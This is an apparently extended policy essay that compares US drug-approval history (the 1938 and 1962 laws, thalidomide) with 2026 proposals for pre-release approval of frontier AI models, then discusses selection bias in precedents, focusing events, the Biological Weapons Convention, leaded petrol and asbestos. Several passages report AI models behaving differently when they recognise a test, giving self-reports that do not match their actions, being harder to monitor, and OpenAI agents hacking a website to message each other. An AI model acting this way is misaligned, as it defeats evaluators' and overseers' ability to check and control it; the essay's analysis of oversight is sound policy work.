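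Cavers supports only part of that. He agrees that the poisonings led directly to the section on new drugs, and thinks they could have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills. But he writes that there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass. He also saw little sign of an outcry. In five years the New York Times seems to have put the bill on its front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate gallery. Five months after Roosevelt signed the Act, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA asking what had happened to the bill.

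The poisonings also did little to settle the other disputes. In 1938 Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission. The apple growers persuaded the House to adopt a provision that made it so easy for courts to block the new rules that the secretary of agriculture said he would rather keep the 1906 Act. Negotiators softened the provision only at the end.

Cavers had helped write the bill and called himself a biased judge, so he may have overrated its chances. Junod finds it hard to say when, or whether, it would have passed without public support. Still, the disaster probably had more effect on what the law contained than on whether one passed. In under a year, premarket approval went from politically impossible to passing the Senate without debate.

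### Thalidomide

In 1957 a German company began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill and a safe remedy for morning sickness. It was on sale in dozens of countries by 1960, when an application to sell it in the United States reached Frances Kelsey, who was in her first month as an FDA reviewer. She knew of reports of nerve problems in people who had taken it for more than 18 months, and she judged the company's evidence of safety inadequate. According to Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, she held out even though the company made dozens of visits to press its case and some of her own colleagues called her unreasonable.

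In 1961 reports arrived from Europe of severe birth defects in children whose mothers had taken thalidomide. The drug harmed at least 10,000 children, many of them born without arms or legs, and there were many stillbirths and miscarriages.

A Cato Institute article (2024) points out that the FDA was still reviewing the application when the news came, though Javorsky writes that Kelsey rejected it. Under a 1954 regulation, a plainly incomplete application did not count as filed, so the 60 days did not start. A reviewer who kept finding gaps could therefore hold up a drug without formally refusing it.

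The Cato article, which criticizes the 1962 law, argues that the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide eventually. It quotes two drug researchers who thought that even the stricter 1962 rules would not have kept the drug out. This is plausible, because Kelsey's doubts were about nerve damage and weak evidence, not birth defects. A trial that followed only the people taking the drug would have missed the worst harm, which appeared months later in their children. Kelsey's delay was enough because other countries had already allowed the drug on sale, and the birth defects came to light there while she was still withholding approval.

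### The 1962 amendments

Before the thalidomide disaster, Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices, and a drug bill was pending. The drug industry had attracted many hostile headlines, but the bill would probably have failed without thalidomide. After the disaster, Congress passed it unanimously, and it became law on October 10, 1962.

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* still reflect the earlier debate about prices. They include sections on standard drug names, advertising and patent information. A doctor who knows a drug's standard name, for example, can more easily prescribe a cheaper version.

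The main change was to what a company had to prove, and what happened if the agency did nothing.

| Law | Evidence required before sale | If the agency did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | None | The product stayed on sale |
| 1938 | Tests showing that the drug was safe | The company could start selling on the 60th day |
| 1962 | Tests showing safety, and "substantial evidence" that the drug worked | The company could not sell |

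The amendments defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including studies in patients, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug did what its label claimed. The government had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. Companies had to keep records of what happened to patients after a drug went on sale, and the government could suspend an approval immediately if the drug posed an imminent hazard.

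The requirement to prove that a drug worked had little to do with thalidomide, which was dangerous rather than ineffective. The FDA had also used the 1938 Act to keep it off the market. The disaster gave Congress a reason to pass a bill that dealt largely with other problems.

The FDA applied the new standard to older drugs too. In the 1950s, it had cleared a company's products containing a citrus extract. The company offered no well-controlled studies showing that the products worked, and the FDA withdrew its approval. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1973.

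### What drug approval depends on

Drug approval relies on conditions that are easy to overlook because medicine meets them so well. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes several of them.

The regulator needs a definite product to judge and a maker it can identify. A drug is a particular molecule, so the pill on sale contains the same substance that the company tested. A company that develops a drug usually patents it and has to register it before testing it on people, which makes it hard for the company to stay hidden. There are many drug companies, but not too many to supervise, and only a few work on any one disease.

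The harm has to show up in a form that a trial can measure. Researchers know many of the ways a drug can injure someone, such as by damaging the liver, and they have standard tests for them. If a trial has enough patients, they can estimate how often an injury occurs. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000. The chance that a trial of $n$ patients includes at least one such case is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

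If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, a trial of 300 patients has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case, and a trial of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. Even then, the researchers have to recognise the harm, which was the problem with thalidomide.

Finally, the regulator must be able to keep an unapproved product off the market. The FDA can stop a company from marketing a drug to doctors, without whom it would make few sales. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) attributes the agency's power to this control, and that power drops significantly once a drug is on sale. Insurers help by refusing to pay for unapproved treatments. Companies also have reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because they make most of their profit from new drugs and will need its approval again.

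### The dispute over costs and benefits

The FDA approved an average of about 50 innovative drugs a year in the late 1950s and about 17 a year in the late 1960s. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an influential estimate of the cost of the 1962 amendments. He compared consumers' gains from having fewer ineffective drugs on sale with their losses from some effective drugs never being introduced, as the Becker Friedman Institute explains.

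Peltzman concluded that the amendments had done more harm than good. According to Reason's *Spotlight*, a sympathetic profile, he found that they had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the share of drugs that did not work. He put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

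Estimates like this got an "exceedingly chilly reception" from policymakers, according to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website. The essay accepts that there is no obvious way to tell whether the FDA approves drugs too readily or rejects them too readily. The answer depends partly on how people weigh deaths caused by bad drugs against deaths from the lack of good ones. Victims of the second kind are also much harder to identify.

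The amendments may not have caused the whole decline. Economists have suggested many other explanations, and the trend continued long afterwards. Javorsky notes that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. That is more than six halvings, and the doubling of costs that Peltzman found would account for only one. Later regulation may explain some of the rest, but so may the fact that researchers had already found the easiest drugs.

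Peltzman's figures also concern the 1962 rule that a drug must work, so they are not an argument against testing for safety. The 1938 Act kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies while the FDA was still approving new drugs at a record rate. The case for the 1962 rule rests more on the knowledge it produced. AI Now cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that little was known about how drugs worked until companies had to produce evidence to get them approved. This benefit is real but hard to put a monetary value on, and Peltzman's comparison leaves most of it out.

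More recent research has studied how to run the system faster and at lower cost. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that after Congress renewed a generic drug programme in 2017 with lower barriers to entry, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. It estimates that this discouraged some innovation but that consumers gained more than they lost. It also finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits. This is good evidence that delay can be very harmful, but weaker evidence against requiring trials, since the vaccines went through large ones before the public received them.

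Fast reviews can cause problems too. Daniel Carpenter, who has studied the deadlines that Congress set for FDA reviews, wants legislators to consider the quality of reviews as well as their speed. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), he argues that the way to get timely decisions is to pay for enough staff.

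## An FDA for AI

In a 2017 article, "An FDA for Algorithms", the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would review the most dangerous algorithms before companies could sell them. He doubted that lawsuits and criminal law, which mostly apply after harm has occurred, would be adequate for software this complex.

The idea reached the US Senate in May 2023, when the psychologist Gary Marcus told a hearing that he wanted an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for large-scale AI deployment. Sam Altman also testified, and his company, OpenAI, openly favoured licensing powerful models at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Two days after the hearing, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a bill for a commission to oversee digital platforms. Libertarian writers quickly attacked the idea of an FDA for AI, which Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for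 Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, took as perhaps the best evidence that people were seriously considering it.

In 2024 the AI Now Institute drew lessons for AI from the FDA's history, including that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale.

### From Hassett's remark to the December bills

President Trump began his second term by scrapping Biden-era safety reviews of frontier models. In spring 2026 he changed course, largely because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company withheld from the public over safety concerns. By May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that future models should be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as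 Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported.

Later that month Trump withdrew a draft order hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. The order he signed on June 2 kept the review voluntary and cut it from 90 days to 30, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes Section 3(c), which rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

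Officials' next actions were harder to call voluntary. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced the company to withdraw them. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. The administration lifted the limits on that model, GPT-5.6, in July, but an official denied having cleared it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House decided in August to show its vetting framework only to a select group of companies.

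Congress then began to work on a formal version. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to give the federal government the power to block unsafe models and to place a legal duty of care on AI companies, but their draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December 4 there were three main proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

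| Measure | Status | Who tests the model | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | In force | Federal agencies, if the company agrees | None on paper |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
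| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce secretary can block a model |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would create a full licensing system. The difference between an approval rule and a power to block matters most when the regulator does nothing. The company then has to wait under an approval rule, as in the 1962 drug law, but can go ahead under a power to block, as in the 1938 law.

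### The argument for approval

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a company to run tests before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the results to decide whether the company may take that step. A fee or a form can keep products off the market without producing evidence, while a testing rule without a veto produces evidence but gives the company less reason to test well. By this definition, the MONITOR Act would be approval regulation, but the June order is not, regardless of what officials did informally.

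The case for applying such a system to AI has four premises:

1. A model is a product that a law can define.
2. Tests before release predict the harm a model will do afterwards.
3. The harm begins at release, not during development.
4. Refusing approval removes the danger.

Carpenter and Ezell find weaknesses in all four, but none that they treat as fatal. They call how well drug approval fits frontier AI an empirical question whose answer could change.

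### Whether a model is a definable product

A drug company sells the same molecule it tested, but an AI developer may test a model and then, within months, retrain it slightly, connect it to a web browser and change its instructions. Customers can modify it too. Any of these changes can alter the risk, and Carpenter and Ezell see no settled rule for deciding when a modified model becomes a new one that needs fresh approval.

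A regulator that reviewed every update to an AI model would need a very large staff, but exempting small changes could let harmful ones through. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, which was already on sale, made the model sycophantic, and OpenAI's own tests missed the problem. A regulator that reviewed only new models would not have reviewed that update.

Regulators also need to define the product in order to learn from experience with it. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same substance. But if two hospitals run the same AI model with different tools and filters, regulators may learn little about one hospital's system from a failure at the other.

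A law could instead approve a particular combination of model, tools and safeguards, and require a new application when the developer changed any part that mattered. This would be workable for the few large developers that sell access through their own servers, but would work poorly for the many businesses that build on someone else's model. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these businesses often have less expertise than the developer and cannot see important information about the model, yet their choices may determine how dangerous the model is.

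### Whether tests predict harm

Drug regulators usually know which injuries to look for. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell describe two kinds of ignorance. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities, while under deep ambiguity they can't list them all.

Testers can only look for dangers that someone has imagined. In banking, for example, American regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Yet Carpenter and Ezell also warn that regulators would never approve anything if they imposed the strictest rules whenever someone could imagine a catastrophe.

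The best evidence on a drug usually comes from phase III trials, which test it in large groups of patients after smaller studies of toxicity and effectiveness. Model evaluations have comparable steps, but most differ from those in drug testing in ways that affect the conclusion.

| Step | Phase III drug trial | Evaluation of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the product | One molecule at a stated dose | One version of the model, with the tools and instructions testers give it |
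| Choose what to measure | Outcomes named in advance, such as deaths | Abilities and behaviour that testers have thought of |
| Choose the subjects | Patients with the disease | Tasks that testers have written |
| Make a comparison | Random assignment to the new drug, or to a placebo or older treatment | Usually the scores of other models |
| Count the harm | Injuries to patients over months or years | Harmful actions, mostly in simulations, over hours or days |
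| Draw a conclusion | Likely effect on similar patients | Likely effect on all users, including attackers, and on connected systems |
| Follow up | Further trials and injury reports | Monitoring of a model that may since have changed |

AI testers have one large advantage, which is that they can repeat a test thousands of times without recruiting anyone. If a model completes $n$ independent runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is roughly

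$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. That would be reassuring for many drugs, but a model that handled 10 million tasks a day could still fail up to 10,000 times daily. If the testers did 300,000 runs instead, again without a failure, the limit would fall to 100 failures a day.

The formula works only if the test runs resemble ordinary use. A patient's liver reacts to a drug in much the same way in a trial as outside it, but a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. A regulator who had seen the UK AI Security Institute's reassuring results for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but not Anthropic's much worse ones, would probably have approved both models.

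Asking a model what it would do is even less reliable, because its answers may not match what it does, as with Mythos 5. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports a further difficulty, which is that GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models.

These results concern how a model behaves. Tests of what it can do are more reliable, at least in computer security. Just Security points out that a model either exploits a real software flaw or doesn't, which is much easier to judge than whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The June order uses this kind of test, directing the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop a classified benchmark and set the level of hacking ability at which a model qualifies for review.

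A hacking test still measures a stand-in for the harm. Drug regulators also use stand-ins, and in some fields they approve most new drugs on early signs such as tumour growth, because waiting to count deaths would take too long. Researchers can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, though they still argue about how well this works. AI has no comparable record linking benchmark scores to damage in the world. Until it does, a high score is a good reason for caution, but a low one offers little reassurance because the testers may have failed to bring out what the model can do.

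### Whether the harm begins at release

Much of the alarm in 2026 was about models that developers were still testing. In May, OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. Irwin cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks before the public found out. The UK AI Security Institute's incident happened during a safety evaluation. An approval system that required more such testing could therefore cause harm unless the tests were better contained.

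Carpenter and Ezell see little risk that anyone will seize and use a failed drug, which usually sits on a shelf. But an AI model that fails its safety tests may still be very capable. Someone could steal it, and the developer can keep using it for its own work.

This is a serious objection to a gate that applies only at public release, but drug law also has an earlier gate. In the United States, a drug needs "investigational new drug" status before anyone studies it in people. Under a similar rule for AI, a company would have to ask permission before giving a new model internet access or using it widely internally. The precedent therefore supports an earlier gate than the MONITOR Act's approval rule, which applies at release.

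In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other supporters, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate for mandatory independent testing before companies deploy models "both internally and externally". The SAFE AI Act would require tests at both points and let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval even earlier, for large training runs or the data centres that host them.

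### Whether refusal removes the danger

When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, patients mostly don't receive it. If a regulator refused to approve an AI model, ordinary customers wouldn't get access, but the model's weights would still exist, and an open-weight model might match it within months.

A country can also protect itself less by refusing a dangerous AI model than by refusing a dangerous drug. A bad drug sold in Germany mainly harms people who take it there, and Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the US market while evidence against it built up abroad. A model released in one country can attack computers in any other, and a pathogen made with its help could spread internationally. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international rules matter more for AI than for medicines. Without such rules, developers might also move to countries with looser requirements.

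Once an open-weight model is published, though, nobody can recall the copies, so a government that wants to stop such a model has to do so before publication. Requiring approval would be useful even if it only delayed the release, because software makers could use the time to fix flaws that the model can find.

### Delay, favour and foreign competition

Opponents of requiring approval argue that delay also harms people. The Cato Institute and other critics of the FDA have long made this argument about patients who go without useful drugs, and it applies to AI models that help with medicine or computer security. Libertarian critics of an FDA for AI prefer existing tools such as lawsuits and self-regulation.

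A review also shortens a model's lead over its competitors. If a rival is six months behind, a 90-day review takes up half of that lead. The administration's concern about China helps explain why Trump abandoned the May draft.

The length of the delay depends heavily on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a release gate is only as strong as the capacity of the agency doing the evaluations, in this case the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. If the agency were understaffed, companies would wait in a queue under the MONITOR Act's approval rule, while under a power to block, models would go on sale without a proper check.

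The events of 2026 gave opponents a new argument, that a government that decides who may release a valuable product can reward friends and punish enemies. The White House was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of its models when the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using them. That doesn't prove retaliation, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the framework is secret. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the arrangement is equivalent to licensing and warns about the president's history of retaliation. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* adds that the government has gained this control without a law or a regulatory agency.

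Companies can also shape the rules in their own favour. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release.

A statute could reduce the risk of favouritism by requiring published standards, written reasons and a right to appeal. The 1962 drug law gave companies a hearing when the government did not approve their applications. But all three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive and answers to the president. Congress moved the air accident investigator out of the transport department because of a milder conflict of interest, so supporters of AI approval have good reason to ask for the same independence.

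Carpenter and Ezell offer an encouraging precedent on foreign competition. European countries once had weaker drug rules than the United States, but they tightened them, even though many people would have expected America to relax its own. Many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. AI may not follow this pattern, because Americans can download a foreign open-weight model without the approval that a foreign drug maker needs to reach American patients.

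### The evidence that approval would produce

Supporters' best reply is that requiring approval changes what companies learn about their products, even if the regulator never rejects one. A company normally stops testing once it is confident enough to release a product. If the regulator requires more confidence than that, the company has to keep testing.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Let $p$ be the initial probability that a model is dangerous, and let $f$ be the chance that a dangerous model fails any one test. Assume that a safe model never fails and that the tests are independent. After $k$ clean tests, the probability that the model is dangerous is

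$$P_k = \frac{p(1-f)^k}{p(1-f)^k + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10 per cent and $f$ is 20 per cent. A company that accepts a 5 per cent risk can stop after four clean tests, but a regulator that insists on 0.5 per cent needs 14.

The same calculation shows that the result depends heavily on the quality of the tests. If the dangerous model usually recognises a test and behaves well, so that $f$ is only 2 per cent, the regulator needs 154 clean tests. If the model always recognises the test, $f$ is zero and no amount of testing will lower the risk below 10 per cent. An approval rule would then create a great deal of paperwork without improving safety. It might even do harm by persuading customers that a government review had ruled out a danger it could not detect.

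Regulators can respond by changing what they require. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA can set rules for trials because it can refuse to approve a drug. An AI regulator with the same power could demand more realistic tests, access to the model's internal workings, or records of failed experiments. Companies that expect to need approval again would have a reason to cooperate. A voluntary system can include the same requests, but, as Just Security argues, it cannot bind developers that decline to take part. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, likewise wants a law to extend independent monitoring to every company, including those that have not asked for it.

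The veto is less useful after the regulator approves a product. Companies committed to 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 but had completed only 26 of them five years later, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. An AI regulator would depend even more on what happened after release, so it would need a way to suspend approval when a developer stopped supplying evidence.

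### When approval could work

Carpenter and Ezell think approval is most plausible if the industry stays small. High training costs could limit the industry to a few companies with the money and staff to meet heavy reporting requirements. The firms that supply computing power would also see large training runs, making it harder to develop a model in secret. This is uncomfortable for supporters of approval, because a concentrated industry gives a few companies a great deal of power, and costly reviews could help them keep it.

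Oversight would have to grow as well. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks give regulators hundreds of measurements every quarter. AI developers face nothing similar, and many are reluctant to share details of their models. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could start with registration and incident reports, use them to learn which tests are informative, and require approval later. Drug regulation developed roughly this way, but it took most of a century. Carpenter and Ezell admit that this gradual approach is a poor plan if the worst harm comes early and cannot be undone.

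Just Security's narrower proposal needs less time. Congress could require review only for dangerous hacking ability, where the tests are most objective, and leave other risks to other laws. If a model scored above the threshold, the regulator could let the developer release it first to a limited group, such as companies that maintain important software, and watch what happened, rather than blocking its release indefinitely.

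That would resemble a clinical trial more closely than any laboratory benchmark, because the evidence would come from real use. The limited release of GPT-5.6 was a rough version of this, although Altman told employees that it was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). To learn much from such a release, the regulator would have to decide beforehand what to measure and what result would justify expanding it. The first users would also need to be able to contain a failure before it harmed others, whereas patients in a drug trial rarely have to protect anyone but themselves.

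## Which precedents are chosen and which are left out

The NTSB, the aviation reporting scheme, the Moscow–Washington hotline, the IAEA and the FDA are cited largely because they have lasted for decades and have each plausibly prevented harm. But it is hard to tell from these successes alone what made them work, because institutions that failed may have had the same features.

### Learning only from successes

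Selection on the outcome means drawing lessons only from cases that ended in success. Suppose governments have founded 100 institutions to control dangerous technologies, and 20 have succeeded. In 18 of the 20 successes, only a few actors could cause harm with the technology, but the same was true of 60 of the 80 failures.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | 18 | 60 | 18 of 78, or 23% |
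| Many actors | 2 | 20 | 2 of 22, or 9% |

Having few actors multiplies an institution's chance of success by about two and a half, but more than three-quarters of the institutions with few actors failed, so another such institution would probably fail too. A researcher who studied only the successes would find few actors in 90 per cent of them, and might wrongly conclude that having few actors nearly guarantees success.

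The successes alone can't even show that the number of actors matters. Let $m$ be the number of failures that had few actors. The success rate with few actors is then

$$\frac{18}{18 + m}$$

The 20 successes look the same whether $m$ is 72 or 8, but the rate differs. It is 20 per cent when $m$ is 72, the same as with many actors, and 69 per cent when $m$ is 8, compared with 3 per cent with many actors.

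The two successes with many actors are enough to show that success does not strictly require having few actors. But the argument from precedent also depends on the preconditions making success likely, which nobody can check without looking at failures.

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how this mistake had affected research on economic growth. Many scholars believed that repressing labour helped poor countries grow, because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had all controlled their workers while growing fast. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression from 1, for free unions, to 4, for unions that were illegal or under complete state control. Differences in repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth between 1960 and 1982 within East Asia, but 7 per cent across the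 developing world, where the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, since other factors could be hiding a real effect.

The East Asian result is the more worrying one for AI policy, because a specialist could have chosen those countries without thinking about growth, and the region happened to grow unusually fast. Someone looking for AI precedents among famous American safety agencies may make the same mistake, since agencies often become famous by succeeding.

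Failures also leave less behind to study. Organisational researcher Jerker Denrell points out that companies with bad strategies close or change course, so information about those strategies becomes scarce. He tells students that all successful executives brush their teeth, according to Krakovsky (2004). Persistence is a more serious example, since successful founders tend to have it but spectacular failure also requires it. The US cyber board lasted about three years and finished three reviews, so future researchers will find much less to read about it than about the NTSB.

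Denrell adds that people describe the same behaviour differently once they know how it turned out. Frances Kelsey's refusal to be hurried into approving thalidomide now looks like vigilance, but critics of the FDA might cite it as obstruction if the drug had been safe.

Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) simulated different rules for choosing cases and found that some were far more reliable than others for drawing conclusions about causes. *Insights and Pitfalls* argues that researchers who study a few cases in depth should worry about selection bias even if they don't want to generalise.

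### Why many disasters change little

The hope that a warning shot will bring AI reform also relies on a selective set of precedents. The Grand Canyon collision and the thalidomide disaster are famous partly because new laws followed them. To know how often disasters lead to reform, one would have to count the disasters that led to no reform as well.

The most influential theory of how such chances arise comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who published it in 1984. He described three streams that flow separately most of the time:

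- problems that compete for officials' attention
- policies that specialists have worked out as possible remedies
- politics, including elections, interest groups and the national mood.

Major change becomes possible when all three come together in a "window of opportunity". A disaster can push a problem to the top of the agenda overnight, but a workable remedy may take decades to develop, and officials soon turn to something else, so anyone who starts drafting after the disaster is usually too late. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) therefore describes policymaking as ready-made solutions chasing problems. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that many windows open but most close before anyone can use them. The aviation plan of 1956 and the drug bills of 1938 and 1962 fit the theory well, because people had begun work on each before the disaster that helped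 it pass.

Thomas Birkland later defined focusing events more precisely. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, do or threaten harm to a particular place or community, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention they will attract. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, report that many disasters never lead to serious consideration of new policies. Policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after a single event. US aviation reform, for example, followed three fatal collisions in two years.

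Public attention alone does not bring reform on a divisive subject. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act the next year. School shootings also get enormous attention in the United States but seldom change the law, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. People already disagree in this way about the AI break-ins of 2026, which some see as a loss of control and others as bad engineering.

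Organised advocates are important. Birkland argues in a conference paper that a focusing event gives them arguments for a change they already wanted. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes visible advocates, such as lobbyists, from hidden ones, such as analysts and academics. Opponents of reform have both kinds too. A new law may achieve very little, since many laws passed after disasters just give more money to existing programmes.

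The failure of the Baruch Plan showed that even Hiroshima did not lead directly to reform. According to an essay from RWTH Aachen, a German university, it is too simple to say that the shock convinced world leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

If Kingdon is right, the AI bills now before Congress could be useful even if they fail, because a later Congress would have something to pass after a disaster. That is a reason to write detailed proposals now, but it doesn't show that the proposals would work.

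### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible.

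Western governments learned how large the programme was after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been at the time and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Few countries could have run a biological weapons programme as large as the Soviet one, so the "few actors" precondition held reasonably well. The shared interest precondition only seemed to hold, because the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969 and Soviet leaders apparently preferred a ban that bound their rival while they secretly broke it. The Sverdlovsk leak could have been a warning shot, but it took 13 years to establish the cause.

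Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies could raise the same objection about secrets to inspections of their data centres.

In one respect, the Biological Weapons Convention is a closer match for AI than nuclear safeguards are. Equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, which is why the Soviet weapons programme's civilian cover worked so well. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that an AI system that helps chemists find drugs could similarly help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They suggest the convention as a possible model for international control, with tiers of laboratories and separate bodies to authorise and close them. They acknowledge that it has no inspection agency but do not mention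 the Soviet programme.

The convention has had some value. Most countries seem to have kept to it, and governments that want biological weapons have to hide them. But the Soviet case is strong evidence against relying on promises alone when a country would gain a lot by cheating.

### Leaded petrol and asbestos

In 1923 American companies began selling petrol containing tetraethyl lead, an additive that stopped engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 the additive killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and made dozens more ill. Several local authorities banned the fuel, and in 1925 its maker suspended sales while the US surgeon general arranged an inquiry.

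The deaths were a textbook focusing event because they were sudden, had a clear cause, and received heavy newspaper coverage. But the inquiry spent only a few months examining drivers and garage workers, and in 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended more research, which the industry largely funded and controlled for about 40 years.

US regulators began to limit lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to meet new limits on other pollutants. As refiners used less lead, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. The United States banned leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

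Leaded gasoline met the precondition of having few actors, since one company, Ethyl, long dominated the American supply of the lead additive. That should have made the industry easy to regulate, but it also let a few companies control most of the research into whether their product was safe. This seriously complicates AI proposals, which usually count a concentrated industry as an advantage, because frontier laboratories also hold most of the evidence about their own models.

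*AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) draws on aviation, biotechnology and the internet to argue for industry initiative and gradual, risk-based rules. Those may be good lessons from those industries, but leaded petrol is a counterexample. Its makers also took the initiative, and gradual policymaking left the fuel on sale for over 70 years.

Asbestos took even longer. In the late 1890s, British factory inspectors described how it harmed workers, but Britain did not ban the last type until 1999. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in 1991. The agency banned chrysotile, the only type that companies still imported, in 2024. By 1991 hardly anyone doubted that asbestos killed people, so the court's decision shows that a regulator can be stopped from acting long after the danger is clear.

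Slow harms like these rarely produce a single event that everyone notices. They usually become known through statistics, and reform then depends on people who campaign for years. Cairney describes how tobacco campaigners combined evidence about disease with appeals about children, estimates of the economic cost and talk of an "epidemic". Someone who studies only reforms that followed disasters will miss this route, which may be the more likely one for AI harms that build up gradually, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs.

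### Laboratory safety after Covid-19

In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revealed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax because a laboratory had failed to kill its samples properly. Weeks later, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill. From October 2014 until December 2017, the government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous.

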